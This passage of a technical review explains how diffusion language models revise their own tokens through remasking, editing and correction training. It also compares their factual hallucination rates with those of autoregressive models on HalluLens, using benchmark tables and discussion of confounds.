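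During decoding, each pass of the network scores the visible tokens and predicts the masked ones. The program then remasks the lowest-scoring tokens and fills other positions in the same step. Fomenko, Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues (2026) point out in *NAVIRA* that this procedure is flawed because the predictions come from a pass in which the low-scoring tokens were still visible. The program may remove "Paris" and, in the same step, fill in "France" because "Paris" was there. NAVIRA runs the network twice per step, first to score the tokens and mask the low-scoring ones, then to make predictions without them.

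NAVIRA also chooses the tokens to remove at random, giving a token with score $s_i$ a chance proportional to $e^{-s_i/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. Always removing the lowest-scoring tokens tends to target the same positions repeatedly, including valid but rare words. Names and dates are often rare words, so this could matter for factual text.

RemeDi uses a second stack of transformer layers to score every position, masked or visible. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Settle Too Early*, train it on texts in which they mask a fraction $t$ of the tokens and replace a fraction $0.4\,t(1-t)$ of the rest with random ones, which is 10% when half the text is masked. The target score is 1 for an intact token, 0 for a replaced one, and, for a mask, the probability that the network gives to the right token. A second training stage uses reinforcement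 learning to reward whole generations that end in a good answer.

At each decoding step, the program ranks all positions together by score and keeps only the highest-scoring ones visible. The number it keeps rises steadily to the full length. If a visible token falls too far down the ranking, the program masks it again.

Huang and colleagues trace one such revision in a passage about statistical models. The model had written the verb "making" before its object was settled. By step 424, the next words were "tests and estimators", and "making" received a low score. The program masked it, and at step 425 the model replaced it with "developing". The new verb fits better but doesn't change the phrase's accuracy.

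### Learning to correct complete drafts

RemeDi's random replacements differ from the errors a model makes itself. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues, 2026) presents ProSeCo, which trains the model on its own errors instead. ProSeCo masks part of a text, and the network fills in the masked positions with its most likely guesses. The network then reads this completed draft in a second pass and learns to output the original text at every position. The training loss adds a term for this correction to the ordinary masked diffusion loss.

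In an invented example, the response so far is "She sell" followed by two masks. A correction then works as follows.

1. The network fills the masks provisionally, which gives the draft "She sell fresh bread".
2. It reads the whole draft and predicts every position again: "She sells fresh bread". The program can repeat this operation several times.
3. The program copies the new tokens into the positions that were already visible, so "sell" becomes "sells". The other two positions stay masked.
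4. Ordinary unmasking resumes, using the predictions from the last correction pass to choose which blanks to fill.

The user sets how often the program runs this loop and how many passes it takes. The network can change a token without first masking it again, and it can use a provisional ending to correct the beginning.

If a training draft contains "Paris" where the original has "Warsaw", the loss trains the network both to correct errors and to produce the right city. The network can learn a fact this way only if the training texts contain it, in which case it could also learn the fact from ordinary training.

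### Training with random tokens

GIDD changes the noise from the start of pretraining. At each noise level, the token at a position follows the distribution

$$\gamma_t\left[\rho_t\,x + (1-\rho_t)\,u\right] + (1-\gamma_t)\,\mathrm{M}$$

where $x$ is the original token, $u$ is a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary and M is the mask. With $\gamma_t = 0.5$ and $\rho_t = 0.8$, half the positions are masked, 40% keep their original token by design and 10% receive a random one.

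SCDD uses the same distribution as GIDD but different transitions. In *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that GIDD's reverse process can turn visible tokens back into masks, which uses up steps. In SCDD's forward process, a masked position stays masked, so in the reverse process a visible token can change only into another token. Generation still starts from a fully masked response.

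Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction. Suppose a visible token differs from the original, and the program moves from noise level $t$ to a lower level $s$. For a large vocabulary, the probability that the original token takes its place is approximately

$$\frac{\rho_s - \rho_t}{1 - \rho_t}$$

If $\rho$ rises from 0.8 to 0.9, this probability is one half, and it approaches one in the last step, where $\rho_s$ is close to one. A visible token that matches the original almost certainly stays. Standard masked diffusion always keeps visible tokens, whether or not they match the original. During generation the original is unknown, so the formula uses the network's prediction instead. The sampler therefore tends to replace "Paris" when the network predicts another city there, and to keep it otherwise.

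The SCDD paper shows the last two steps of a generated news item. Between steps 127 and 128, "haveulhu a report" becomes "have received a report", and "in an COMM to" becomes "in an email to". The correction doesn't change the sentence's odd suggestion that one of the people facing charges is a Canadian football club's "seventh deaf head coach". The model wrote the item without a prompt, so there is no fact to check it against, but the example shows how text can become fluent without becoming more plausible.

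A model can overwrite tokens without making useful changes. *Sumi* (2026) tested an open model, trained from scratch with uniform noise, by continuing to denoise its finished responses for up to seven more passes. Between 58% and 100% of the revision steps overwrote a token. Yet at most 1% of the final tokens differed from the first version, and accuracy did not change on any task. Most overwritten tokens later changed back, much like the flip-flops in WINO.

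*RES* (2026) found that revision helped another uniform-noise model when its sampler accepted uncertain tokens to save time. In these fast settings, performance fell when the sampler could not change tokens it had already accepted. This is compatible with the *Sumi* result, because the first version in that test already used as many steps as tokens, which leaves few errors from parallel decoding. A fast sampler makes more errors that later context can expose.

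Keeping correct tokens is a separate skill from revising wrong ones, and according to *Know When to Hold 'em* (2026), the standard objective for uniform-noise models barely rewards it. Adding a loss on tokens that the noise had not changed raised the share of them that the models preserved by 26.5 percentage points on average, without making the models worse at revising wrong tokens. Open-dCoder refined its code slightly better when trained without such a loss, but its decoder used low confidence to find errors.

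In *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?*, Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) present PURL, which trains separate outputs to choose which visible tokens to edit and which masks to fill, and trains the main network to predict the tokens. They corrupt the training texts with plausible wrong tokens taken from the model's own predictions. Accuracy fell markedly when they removed the training signal for keeping correct tokens. Delaying editing until more context was available improved accuracy and reduced the number of changes by more than half.

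### Gains over comparable baselines

The next table gives a comparison for each of four methods that limits other differences. Scores are percentages.

| Method and model | Baseline | Test | Baseline score | With the method | Decoding compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, LLaDA-8B | ReMDM on the same fine-tuned model | HumanEval, 512 steps | 34.8 | 39.0 | Equal passes |
| RemeDi without reinforcement learning, from LLaDA-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning, same setup | MATH-500 | 40.1 | 42.7 | Extra scoring layers in each pass |
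| ProSeCo, LLaDA-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning, same data | MATH | 46.6 | 55.1 | Extra correction passes |
| PURL, 16-layer network | PUMA, which never edits | Sudoku, 32 positions per step | 57.4 | 71.6 | Same number of positions filled per step |

PRISM's advantage over random remasking varies with the number of steps. On HumanEval it was 1.8 points at 256 steps, 4.2 at 512 and 0.2 at 1,024. On MBPP, ReMDM was 0.6 points ahead of PRISM at 1,024 steps. Kim and colleagues also found that PRISM corrected 19 of 26 syntax errors on HumanEval. They acknowledge that a per-token score cannot fully capture errors that extend across a whole piece of reasoning.

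In RemeDi's controlled test, learning to remask raised the HumanEval score by 1.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning, or three problems out of 164. Across four benchmarks, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 2.6 points. After both training stages, RemeDi solved 73.2% of HumanEval, compared with 45.7% for LLaDA, but it also had new training data and reinforcement learning.

Schiff and colleagues report ProSeCo's results with and without correction during decoding, so its gain splits into two parts.

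| Fine-tuning of LLaDA-8B | Correction during decoding | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 58.5 | 56.9 | 88.9 | 46.6 |
| Masks and uniform noise | Yes | 64.0 | 56.9 | 89.0 | 48.5 |
| ProSeCo | No | 69.5 | 57.4 | 91.4 | 52.0 |
| ProSeCo | Yes | 72.6 | 69.3 | 92.2 | 55.1 |

On three of the four benchmarks, most of the gain appears before the program corrects anything. Training on flawed drafts seems to make the network better at ordinary unmasking, perhaps because it handles its own errors in the input better. On MBPP, the fourth benchmark, correction accounts for 11.9 of the 12.4 points gained.

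ProSeCo needs two passes per training step, but an ordinary model trained for twice as many steps still scored lower on all four benchmarks. ProSeCo's highest scores came from settings that use more decoding passes than the baseline. Faster settings were still more accurate than the baseline and ran about two to four times as fast, but the baseline fills only one token per pass, so it is easy to beat on speed. The correction loop did not fix errors in a model with ordinary fine-tuning, so it needs ProSeCo's training to work.

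PURL's gain depends almost entirely on how many positions the program fills at once. On Sudoku, it was at most 0.4 points ahead of PUMA with up to 16 positions per step, but 14 points ahead with 32. This supports the view that revision mainly corrects errors caused by parallel decoding.

The other comparisons use text generated without a prompt. Schiff and colleagues measured MAUVE scores with a budget of 1,024 passes. Standard masked diffusion scored 0.042, GIDD 0.356, PRISM 0.527 and ProSeCo 0.604, although GIDD's texts were only half as long. ProSeCo used a quarter as many unmasking steps to offset its correction passes.

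With the same number of passes, a 170-million-parameter model produced more fluent text using NAVIRA's second pass than using PRISM, as measured by another language model's perplexity. The lottery kept the text more varied but, at a fixed temperature, made it less fluent. SCDD reports lower perplexity than earlier diffusion models in fast generation at GPT-2 scale, without a loss of variety. It also claims to be up to twice as efficient as remasking, because replacing a token takes one step while remasking and refilling it takes two. None of these results measures whether the generated statements are true.

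### Token editing in LLaDA2.1

*LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes two models, Mini (16 billion parameters) and Flash (100 billion), that can overwrite their own tokens. Both generate text in blocks, and each pass applies two rules to the current block.

- It fills a mask if the likeliest token has a probability above the threshold $\tau_{\text{mask}}$.
- It replaces a visible token if the likeliest token is a different one and has a probability above the threshold $\tau_{\text{edit}}$.

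The recommended values for careful decoding with Mini are 0.7 and 0.5. With these values, if the response contains "Paris" and the network, given "Poland" nearby, assigns "Warsaw" a probability of 0.6, the program replaces the word immediately. The network is trained for this by restoring both masked and randomly replaced tokens during continued pretraining and instruction fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning.

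The main purpose of editing is to speed up generation. Speedy Mode lowers the threshold for filling masks and relies on editing to repair the rough draft, while Quality Mode keeps the thresholds conservative. The table gives average scores over 33 benchmarks, with the average number of tokens written per pass in brackets.

| Model | LLaDA2.0 | LLaDA2.1, Speedy Mode | LLaDA2.1, Quality Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
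| Flash | 72.4 (3.1) | 72.3 (5.9) | 73.5 (3.6) |
| Mini | 63.4 (2.6) | 62.1 (5.3) | 63.9 (3.1) |

Flash reached 892 tokens per second on HumanEval+ with lower-precision arithmetic, which reduced its accuracy there by three points. At full precision, it reached 747 tokens per second. Its average score in Quality Mode is close to the autoregressive Qwen3-30B's 73.1. Bie and colleagues warn that Speedy Mode can produce poor output in general chat, and that very low thresholds cause stuttering repetitions that editing only partly removes.

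These figures don't show how much editing improves accuracy, because LLaDA2.1 also received reinforcement learning and other changes, and the published comparison doesn't include the same model with editing switched off. A cleaner test is Multi-Block Editing, which lets the model return to finished blocks after writing later ones. On ten benchmarks in Speedy Mode, it raised the average score from 70.7 to 72.7 for Flash and from 57.6 to 58.2 for Mini, but reduced the number of tokens per pass by about an eighth. Flash gained four points on logic puzzles and 6.7 points on a mathematics competition, or two of its 30 problems.

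Token editing cannot change the number of tokens, so *Beyond Replacement* (2026) trains a model to insert and delete tokens while it denoises. The LLaDA2.2 series also uses this method.

### Masking a suspect token instead of overwriting it

LLaDA2.1 can remove a token only if it has a confident replacement. *Targeted Remasking* gives the example "He felt very purple". Mini gives "purple" a probability of 0.00002, but "sad" gets only 0.12 and "happy" 0.11. No alternative reaches the threshold of 0.5, so the error stays. A program that masks improbable tokens can remove "purple" before choosing a replacement.

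The paper's other main argument is about how a wrong token affects its neighbours. It tested Mini on the sentence "I went to … and visited the … Tower", filling the first gap in different ways while the second stayed masked.

| First gap | Likeliest word for the tower | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| France | Eiffel | 0.97 |
| Mask | Eiffel | 0.82 |
| Japan | Tokyo | 0.91 |
| banana | Eiffel | 0.33 |

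A random word such as "banana" lowers the model's confidence, while a plausible wrong word leads it to a different answer. LLaDA2.1's editor trains on random words but then has to handle plausible ones. Putting a mask in the first gap avoids misleading the model, but only if the program removes "Japan" before the model writes "Tokyo", or removes both words together.

Delaying a replacement can also prevent a bad edit. In one arithmetic question, the correct answer was 857. The program had written the "8" while the other digits were still masked, and the editor replaced it with "6", which had a probability of 0.64. With remasking, the program filled in the "5" and the "7" first and then restored the "8" with a probability of 0.94.

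The experiments kept Mini unchanged and replaced editing with a rule that masks any token whose probability falls below 0.3, at most once per position. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 88.3% on CMATH, a set of Chinese primary-school mathematics problems, but fell from 64% to 61% on HumanEval+. Scores on the other ten benchmarks mostly changed by less than half a point, though instruction following improved by 1.1 points.

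An analysis of the CMATH errors explains the gain. Of the 194 wrong answers with editing, 155 were errors of commitment, in which correct reasoning ended in a corrupted final answer, such as 188 instead of 18. Remasking repaired 92 of these, although 28 other problems now ended in a corrupted answer. The number of reasoning errors barely changed, from 39 to 38.

Several details weaken the case that remasking is generally better than editing. Bie and colleagues report 95.0% on CMATH for the same model with editing, well above the 88.3% that remasking reached here. *Targeted Remasking* attributes such differences to prompts or to how the evaluation extracts answers, so much of the corruption may be specific to this setup. The researcher also chose the remasking setting after comparing 108 of them on 100 problems from the CMATH test set. The two methods didn't use the same number of passes either.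 In that trial, the chosen setting made about 69 remaskings per response, while the original method made 12 edits.

### Results on factual questions

These methods produce clear gains only in mathematics, code, puzzles and measures of text quality. Three of the papers, all using LLaDA2.1, report results on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. The scoring and prompts differ between papers, so only the two numbers within each row are comparable.

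| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA2.0 to LLaDA2.1 in Quality Mode | Flash | 66.9 | 72.9 |
| LLaDA2.0 to LLaDA2.1 in Quality Mode | Mini | 51.3 | 54.2 |
| Adding Multi-Block Editing | Flash | 72.55 | 72.45 |
| Adding Multi-Block Editing | Mini | 53.33 | 53.41 |
| Masking suspect tokens instead of overwriting them | Mini | 30.54 | 30.96 |
| Training the editor on the model's own errors | Mini | 43.71 | 44.59 |

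Flash's six-point rise is the largest, but the newer model had further training, which could have improved its recall or the form of its answers. When Bie and colleagues changed only the amount of revision, by letting the program edit earlier blocks, TriviaQA scores stayed the same while reasoning and code scores mostly rose. This would be expected if revision repairs inconsistencies but does not supply missing facts. The test is not decisive, however, because short answers give cross-block editing less text to revise.

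The last row comes from *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (Yao, 2026). Yao, who also wrote *Targeted Remasking*, trained a small set of additional weights for Mini on wrong tokens that the model itself had predicted. The gain on TriviaQA equals about 158 more correct answers out of 17,944, with slightly fewer passes of the network. The trained model also made fewer edits, 2.4 per response instead of 5.1. Yao attributes the gain to a reduction in harmful edits, arguing that the released model revises its text too much before giving a short factual answer.

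The baseline in this experiment is the released model without further training, so the result does not separate the effect of realistic errors from the effect of extra training on educational text. The larger gain, from 82.3% to 87.8% on CMATH, also came with two and a half times as many passes.

Huang and colleagues tested RemeDi on two sets of multiple-choice science questions. It scored 87.7% on the harder part of ARC, compared with 83.9% for LLaDA. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, it scored 32.6% after fine-tuning and 29.5% after reinforcement learning, while LLaDA 1.5, which does not revise committed tokens, scored 36.9%. Neither test includes the control that Huang and colleagues used for mathematics and code, a model with the same fine-tuning but not trained to remask tokens.

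All these tests score a short final answer or a choice among options. They do not count the false statements in a longer text, such as a biography, where an early error can cause more later errors and revision might help more.

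## Paired comparisons of hallucination rates

*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether diffusion models hallucinate less than autoregressive models. Guo and Tan asked both kinds of model the same questions and counted wrong answers, unsupported claims and refusals. The diffusion model had the higher hallucination rate in both main pairs. Neither diffusion model could change a token once it was committed, and Guo and Tan leave models trained to revise their output, such as RemeDi and LLaDA2.1, to future work.

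### The pairs and the tests

Guo and Tan compared LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B, which has a similar architecture and size, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, which supplied Dream's initial weights. They used the base versions of all four models because instruction tuning changes how readily a model declines to answer. They set the sampling temperature to zero to remove randomness. The diffusion models filled the whole response as one block, with as many denoising steps as tokens. At about one token per step, errors from parallel decoding should be rare.

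The tests come from HalluLens, the benchmark by Bang and colleagues, and measure extrinsic hallucination.

- PreciseWikiQA has 5,000 short questions about facts on Wikipedia pages, from well-known to obscure ones. One example is "Who wrote the dialogue Hortensius?"
- LongWiki has 250 prompts that call for answers of up to 1,024 tokens, for instance on the architecture of a London Underground station.
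- NonExistentRefusal asks for descriptions of 2,000 species and medicines that do not exist. Guo and Tan invented the names by recombining real ones.

Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, wrote the questions and judged the responses. It marked each short answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. It split each long answer into separate claims and checked them against the five most relevant passages of the Wikipedia page. A true claim missing from those passages counted as unsupported, so the scores understate every model's accuracy.

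If a long answer contains $C$ claims and the judge finds $S$ of them supported, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad \text{recall@32} = \min\left(\frac{S}{32},\,1\right)$$

and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. An answer with 40 claims, 16 of them supported, has a precision of 0.40, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.44. Precision alone would reward a model for writing one safe sentence and stopping. Recall penalises this, because an answer needs 32 supported claims for full marks.

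Three human annotators checked the judge by labelling samples from each test, balanced across models and outcomes. The judge agreed with the majority label on 88.0% of 100 short answers, 84.3% of 300 claims from long answers and 91.0% of 100 responses about invented names. The kappa statistic, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.68 to 0.81.

### Results for the base models

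The hallucination rate in the table is the share of answered short questions that the model got wrong. The correct rate is a share of all 5,000 questions.

| Model | Correct rate | Hallucination rate | Refusal rate | Invented names accepted | Long-form precision | Long-form recall | Long-form F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 10.30% | 85.94% | 28.72% | 73.35% | 0.408 | 0.293 | 0.306 |
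| LLaDA-8B | 3.92% | 95.13% | 21.40% | 87.10% | 0.271 | 0.306 | 0.272 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.06% | 89.06% | 18.12% | 94.05% | 0.376 | 0.441 | 0.387 |
| Dream-7B | 6.04% | 92.54% | 26.96% | 98.50% | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.340 |

LLaDA correctly answered fewer than two fifths as many short questions as LLaMA-3, and Dream answered about two thirds as many as Qwen2.5. In long answers, LLaDA had slightly higher recall than LLaMA-3 but much lower precision, so it made about as many supported claims but more unsupported ones. Dream did worse than Qwen2.5 on all three long-form measures. Both diffusion models also accepted more invented names as real than their autoregressive counterparts.

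With so many questions, even the smaller gap in hallucination rates, 3.5 points between Dream and Qwen2.5, is unlikely to be due to chance. The judge is a larger source of error, since it disagreed with people on 12% of short answers. Its mistakes could have produced the gap only if they favoured Qwen2.5. That can't be ruled out, because the human check doesn't give agreement for each model separately.

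The hallucination rate excludes refusals, so it is hard to interpret without the refusal rate. A model could reach a low rate by answering only the easiest questions. The approximate results below are per 100 short questions, including refusals.

| Model | Refused | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 29 | 61 | 10 |
| LLaDA-8B | 21 | 75 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 | 73 | 9 |
| Dream-7B | 27 | 67 | 6 |

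Dream had a higher hallucination rate than Qwen2.5 among the questions it answered, but it gave fewer wrong answers overall because it refused more often. HalluLens calls such refusals "false refusals" because Wikipedia contains the answers, although refusing is better than answering wrongly when the model can't answer correctly. Which of the two models did better depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with a missing one. In the other pair, LLaDA had both a higher hallucination rate and more wrong answers than LLaMA-3, and it gave fewer correct answers.

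### More denoising steps

Guo and Tan repeated the long-form test with 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 denoising steps. At 128 steps, a model commits about eight tokens per step. LLaDA's F1 stayed near 0.27 at every step count, while Dream's rose with each increase, reaching 0.340 at 1,024 steps.

The decoder cannot revise tokens it has committed, so Dream's improvement with more steps is not refinement, though it has been described that way. The number of steps changes how many tokens the decoder commits together and how much context it has when it commits them. Dream therefore seems to make some factual errors because of parallel decoding. LLaDA's flat result would be expected if most of its unsupported claims were errors of knowledge, which committing fewer tokens per step would not remove.

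Guo and Tan attribute the difference to the order in which the models write. In their decoding traces, LLaDA writes almost from left to right, so extra steps change little, while Dream commits words far ahead. On a prompt about the Teton Range in Wyoming, Dream had committed the word "Park" by step 16, while the words before it were still masked.

*Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives reason to doubt this explanation. It finds that Dream generally writes more from left to right than LLaDA does. On HumanEval, Dream scored highest when forced to write strictly left to right, with 52.4% compared with 51.8% for the confidence rule. That comparison tested the instruction-tuned version of Dream on code, so order may still matter in the base model's prose, but a few traces are weak evidence that it does.

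LLaDA's trace on the same prompt also shows deferral. At step 64, the response had a sentence dating the Teton fault, but the name of the geological period and the number of millions of years were still missing. By step 256, LLaDA had filled in the Eocene and about 50 million years. Geologists put the fault's age at roughly 10 million years. The decoder had postponed the words that required factual knowledge, but the additional context did not lead it to the correct date.

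### Broken outputs

Guo and Tan sorted 200 hallucinated outputs into three kinds of failure. Some of the diffusion models' wrong answers were not plausible falsehoods.

- In premature termination, the text stops or breaks off abruptly. One response to a question about an invented medicine was "Sure, I can help you with that", followed by an end-of-text token.
- In incomplete denoising, the model leaves repeated fragments or empty placeholders, as in an answer giving the crew of the U-107 class boats as "____".
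- In context intrusion, the text turns to an unrelated subject, usually mathematics or code.

| Failure | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | 18% | 13% |
| Incomplete denoising | 60% | 44% |
| Context intrusion | 38% | 58% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because some outputs failed in several ways. The percentages are shares of broken outputs, so they don't show how often a diffusion model's answer breaks. That number would help in interpreting the hallucination rates. If the judge marked "a crew of ____" as incorrect, the response raised LLaDA's or Dream's rate even though it made no false claim and a reader would notice the blank immediately.

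Guo and Tan attribute context intrusion to the model committing too early to tokens in a distant position, such as a number, and then having to write text that leads up to them. A simpler possibility is that the model is filling leftover space, since the unrelated text comes after a complete answer in all three of their published examples. When asked who wrote an episode of *The X-Files* called "The Jersey Devil", a model answered Frank Spotnitz (it was Chris Carter) and then filled the remaining space with lines of code. The response had room for 256 tokens, and the answer needed about twenty. A base model has not learned to stop after answering, so an autoregressive one may also keep writing. Guo and Tan give no matching counts for LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5, so it remains uncertain to what extent these failures are specific to diffusion.

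### Instruction-tuned models

An appendix repeats the tests on instruction-tuned models, which are closer to what people use. It adds two diffusion models that started from autoregressive ones, Fast-dLLM v2 (from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and LLaDA2.0-mini (from Ling-mini-2.0).

| Model | Correct rate | Hallucination rate | Refusal rate | Invented names accepted | Long-form precision | Long-form F1 | Median claims |
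|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 16.80% | 81.15% | 10.88% | 96.30% | 0.368 | 0.430 | 48 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 4.66% | 94.80% | 11.56% | 87.10% | 0.352 | 0.218 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10.62% | 86.92% | 18.80% | 79.55% | 0.391 | 0.469 | 54 |
| Dream-7B-Instruct | 6.78% | 93.06% | 11.26% | 47.95% | 0.950 | 0.122 | 2 |
| Fast-dLLM v2 | 8.60% | 91.19% | 2.30% | 78.60% | 0.372 | 0.408 | 43 |
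| Ling-mini-2.0 | 8.96% | 90.58% | 4.82% | 80.20% | 0.329 | 0.429 | 72 |
| LLaDA2.0-mini | 9.52% | 89.89% | 5.86% | 39.25% | 0.335 | 0.369 | 43 |

LLaDA and LLaMA-3 refused almost equally often here, so their short answers are easy to compare. LLaMA-3 answered more than three times as many questions correctly, a wider gap than between the base models. Fast-dLLM v2 had a higher hallucination rate than Qwen2.5, but it also answered nearly every question, including ones that Qwen2.5 declined. LLaDA2.0-mini did slightly better than Ling-mini-2.0 on short questions and on long-form precision. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but this pair doesn't support the view that diffusion models hallucinate more. LLaDA2.0-mini had a lower F1 because its answers were shorter.

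Dream's precision of 0.950 is misleading on its own because the model declined nearly all the long-form prompts or left the answers empty. It made 23 claims across all 250 prompts, compared with 13,281 for Qwen2.5. Its F1 score, though poor, still overstates its performance. The reported recall of 0.066 corresponds to about two supported claims per answer, so the averages seem to cover only the dozen or so responses that contained any claim. Averaged over all 250 prompts, 23 claims would give a recall below 0.003.

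Guo and Tan attribute these empty answers to over-refusal, but their example suggests that early stopping is another cause. The response to the question about the Underground station reads "Acton Town station, designed by Charles Holden," and then ends. This resembles LLaDA's overconfidence in end-of-text tokens when it decodes a long response in one block. That overconfidence may also explain LLaDA's median of only 10 claims.

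The refusals also complicate the results on invented names. Dream often gave a stock reply that it could not provide information on medications, and it would presumably have given the same reply about a real medicine. LLaDA2.0-mini accepted 39.25% of the invented names and Ling-mini-2.0 accepted 80.20%. Of LLaDA2.0-mini's 1,215 refusals, 564 contained the phrase "As of now, there is no" and another 297 began by suggesting a misunderstanding. Ling-mini-2.0 refused 395 times and used no template more than 100 times. Guo and Tan say it is unclear whether LLaDA2.0-mini is better at detecting gaps in its knowledge or learned during fine-tuning to refuse more readily.

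A general tendency to refuse cannot be the whole explanation, because LLaDA2.0-mini refused 61% of the questions about invented things but only 6% of the short questions about real ones, hardly more than Ling-mini-2.0 did. It might still have learned to refuse certain kinds of question, such as requests to describe a medicine with an odd name. Testing the same prompts with obscure but real medicines would show whether it had.

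### Confidence as a reason to decline

Developers could reduce hallucinations by making a model decline to answer when its confidence is low, but this works only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) tested whether this holds for the instruction-tuned LLaDA and Dream, with LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as autoregressive controls. They used mathematics and science questions, with and without typos in the prompts.

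On 400 GSM8K problems, swapping characters in the prompts lowered LLaDA's accuracy from 56.0% to 37.3%, but its average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. The probability that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one dropped from 0.666 to 0.575, where 0.5 is chance. Under the same noise, both autoregressive models kept more of their ability to separate correct from wrong answers by confidence than either diffusion model did. With clean prompts, neither type of model was consistently better at this, and one autoregressive model was worse than LLaDA.

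Yadav and colleagues suggest that the model turns a garbled problem into a coherent one and solves it consistently, so its confidence reflects the response's internal consistency rather than its correctness. A small classifier that read LLaDA's internal states raised the score from 0.575 to 0.665 on the same noisy problems, so the network contains some information about correctness that its confidence doesn't reflect. These tests don't involve recalling facts, and HalluLens prompts contain nothing resembling a typing error except invented names, so the result is only indirect evidence about the hallucination rates above.

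### Other differences within the pairs

Guo and Tan call their comparison a best effort to isolate the generation method. Several other differences could account for part of the gap.

Training data is the most serious confound for LLaDA, which had less than a sixth as much as LLaMA-3. Guo and Tan justify the pairing by the models' similar scores on general benchmarks, but two models can score similarly on those even if one has seen far fewer obscure facts, which many PreciseWikiQA questions test. Kalai and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that facts missing from the training data lead to errors regardless of the order in which a model generates text.

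A later model, iLLaDA, shows how much masked diffusion can gain from more training data. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has about the same size and the same training objective as LLaDA but was trained on 12 trillion tokens. The table compares its base version's MMLU score with those of the earlier models.

| Model | Type | Training tokens | MMLU |
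|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 2.3 trillion | 65.9 |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion, from Qwen2.5 | 18 trillion + 0.6 trillion | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Autoregressive | 18 trillion | 71.9 |
| iLLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 12 trillion | 74.8 |

iLLaDA gained nine points on LLaDA and passed Qwen2.5 with two thirds of its training tokens. LLaDA's weak recall is therefore not an inevitable result of training by masked diffusion. The rise also reflects changes to the architecture and the learning-rate schedule, and possibly better data. After instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 was ahead again on MMLU, by 76.6 to 71.6, which the iLLaDA paper puts down largely to Qwen2.5's reinforcement learning.

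None of iLLaDA's published tests measures hallucination. MMLU lists the possible answers, so a model can do well by recognising facts it could not produce unprompted, and it has no option to decline. Nie and colleagues state that they lacked the computing power for a fully matched comparison with an autoregressive model. Running iLLaDA through HalluLens would be a simple next step.

The second pair avoids the problem of unequal data, but Dream may have lost some of Qwen2.5's knowledge during its diffusion training. Guo and Tan acknowledge that even light retraining changes what a model knows, and Dream's lower MMLU score is consistent with some forgetting. If Dream no longer encodes a fact, its wrong answer about that fact is not evidence about the effect of generation order.

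Fu, Whalen and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion*, come closer to separating knowledge from generation. They trained one network on both next-token prediction and diffusion, so the same weights can write from left to right or by diffusion within blocks. In a controlled test with equal amounts of training, adding the diffusion objective lowered the base model's MMLU score in left-to-right mode only from 76.34 to 75.99. So learning to denoise need not erase much knowledge, at least if training also continues to include next-token prediction, which Dream's training did not do.

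The finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 79.85 on MMLU in left-to-right mode and 78.71 in diffusion mode. Over ten benchmarks, the averages were 63.61 and 63.18. The averages are this close only because diffusion solved four more of the 30 problems in one mathematics competition. Left-to-right decoding was ahead on the other nine benchmarks, by two points on average. The diffusion mode gained speed by writing about 2.6 tokens per pass, which may explain part of its lower scores on those nine. Fu and colleagues did not test hallucination, but their model would suit HalluLens well because both modes use the same weights, so any difference between them would come from decoding.

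The alternative is to train both kinds of model from scratch on the same data. Vicentino (2026) did this in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, using 50 million tokens of simple children's stories and equal numbers of training steps. The diffusion model's stories were more varied but less grammatical. Models this small have few facts to get wrong, so the experiment is a limited test of hallucination. Even with equal training, the fairest point to compare the models is unclear, because the autoregressive model had begun to overfit by step 14,000, while the diffusion model was still improving at step 20,000.

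Block length could also put the diffusion models at a disadvantage. Guo and Tan concede that neither LLaDA nor Dream was explicitly trained to denoise blocks as long as 1,024 tokens, and that hallucination levels in normal use may differ. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) found that extra masks can lower a model's accuracy. They gave each model examples of a simple rule, such as picking out the adjective, mixed with irrelevant examples, and placed extra masks after the one it had to fill. When the model filled all the masks in one step, the extra ones lowered accuracy by up to 23 points for LLaDA's base version and 27 for its instruction-tuned version, compared with 6 and 8 points for Dream's. Replacing the extra masks with dots lowered LLaDA's accuracy much less.

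This probably explains only a little of the gap in hallucination rates. Piskorz and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by unmasking tokens over 40 steps, most fully when they committed the tokens the model was most confident about first. Guo and Tan used far more steps. The harm also grew with prompt length, and HalluLens questions are short. Still, the model has to choose the first words of a LongWiki answer with about a thousand masks in its context. Repeating the test with blocks of 32 tokens would show how much those masks affect the hallucination rate.

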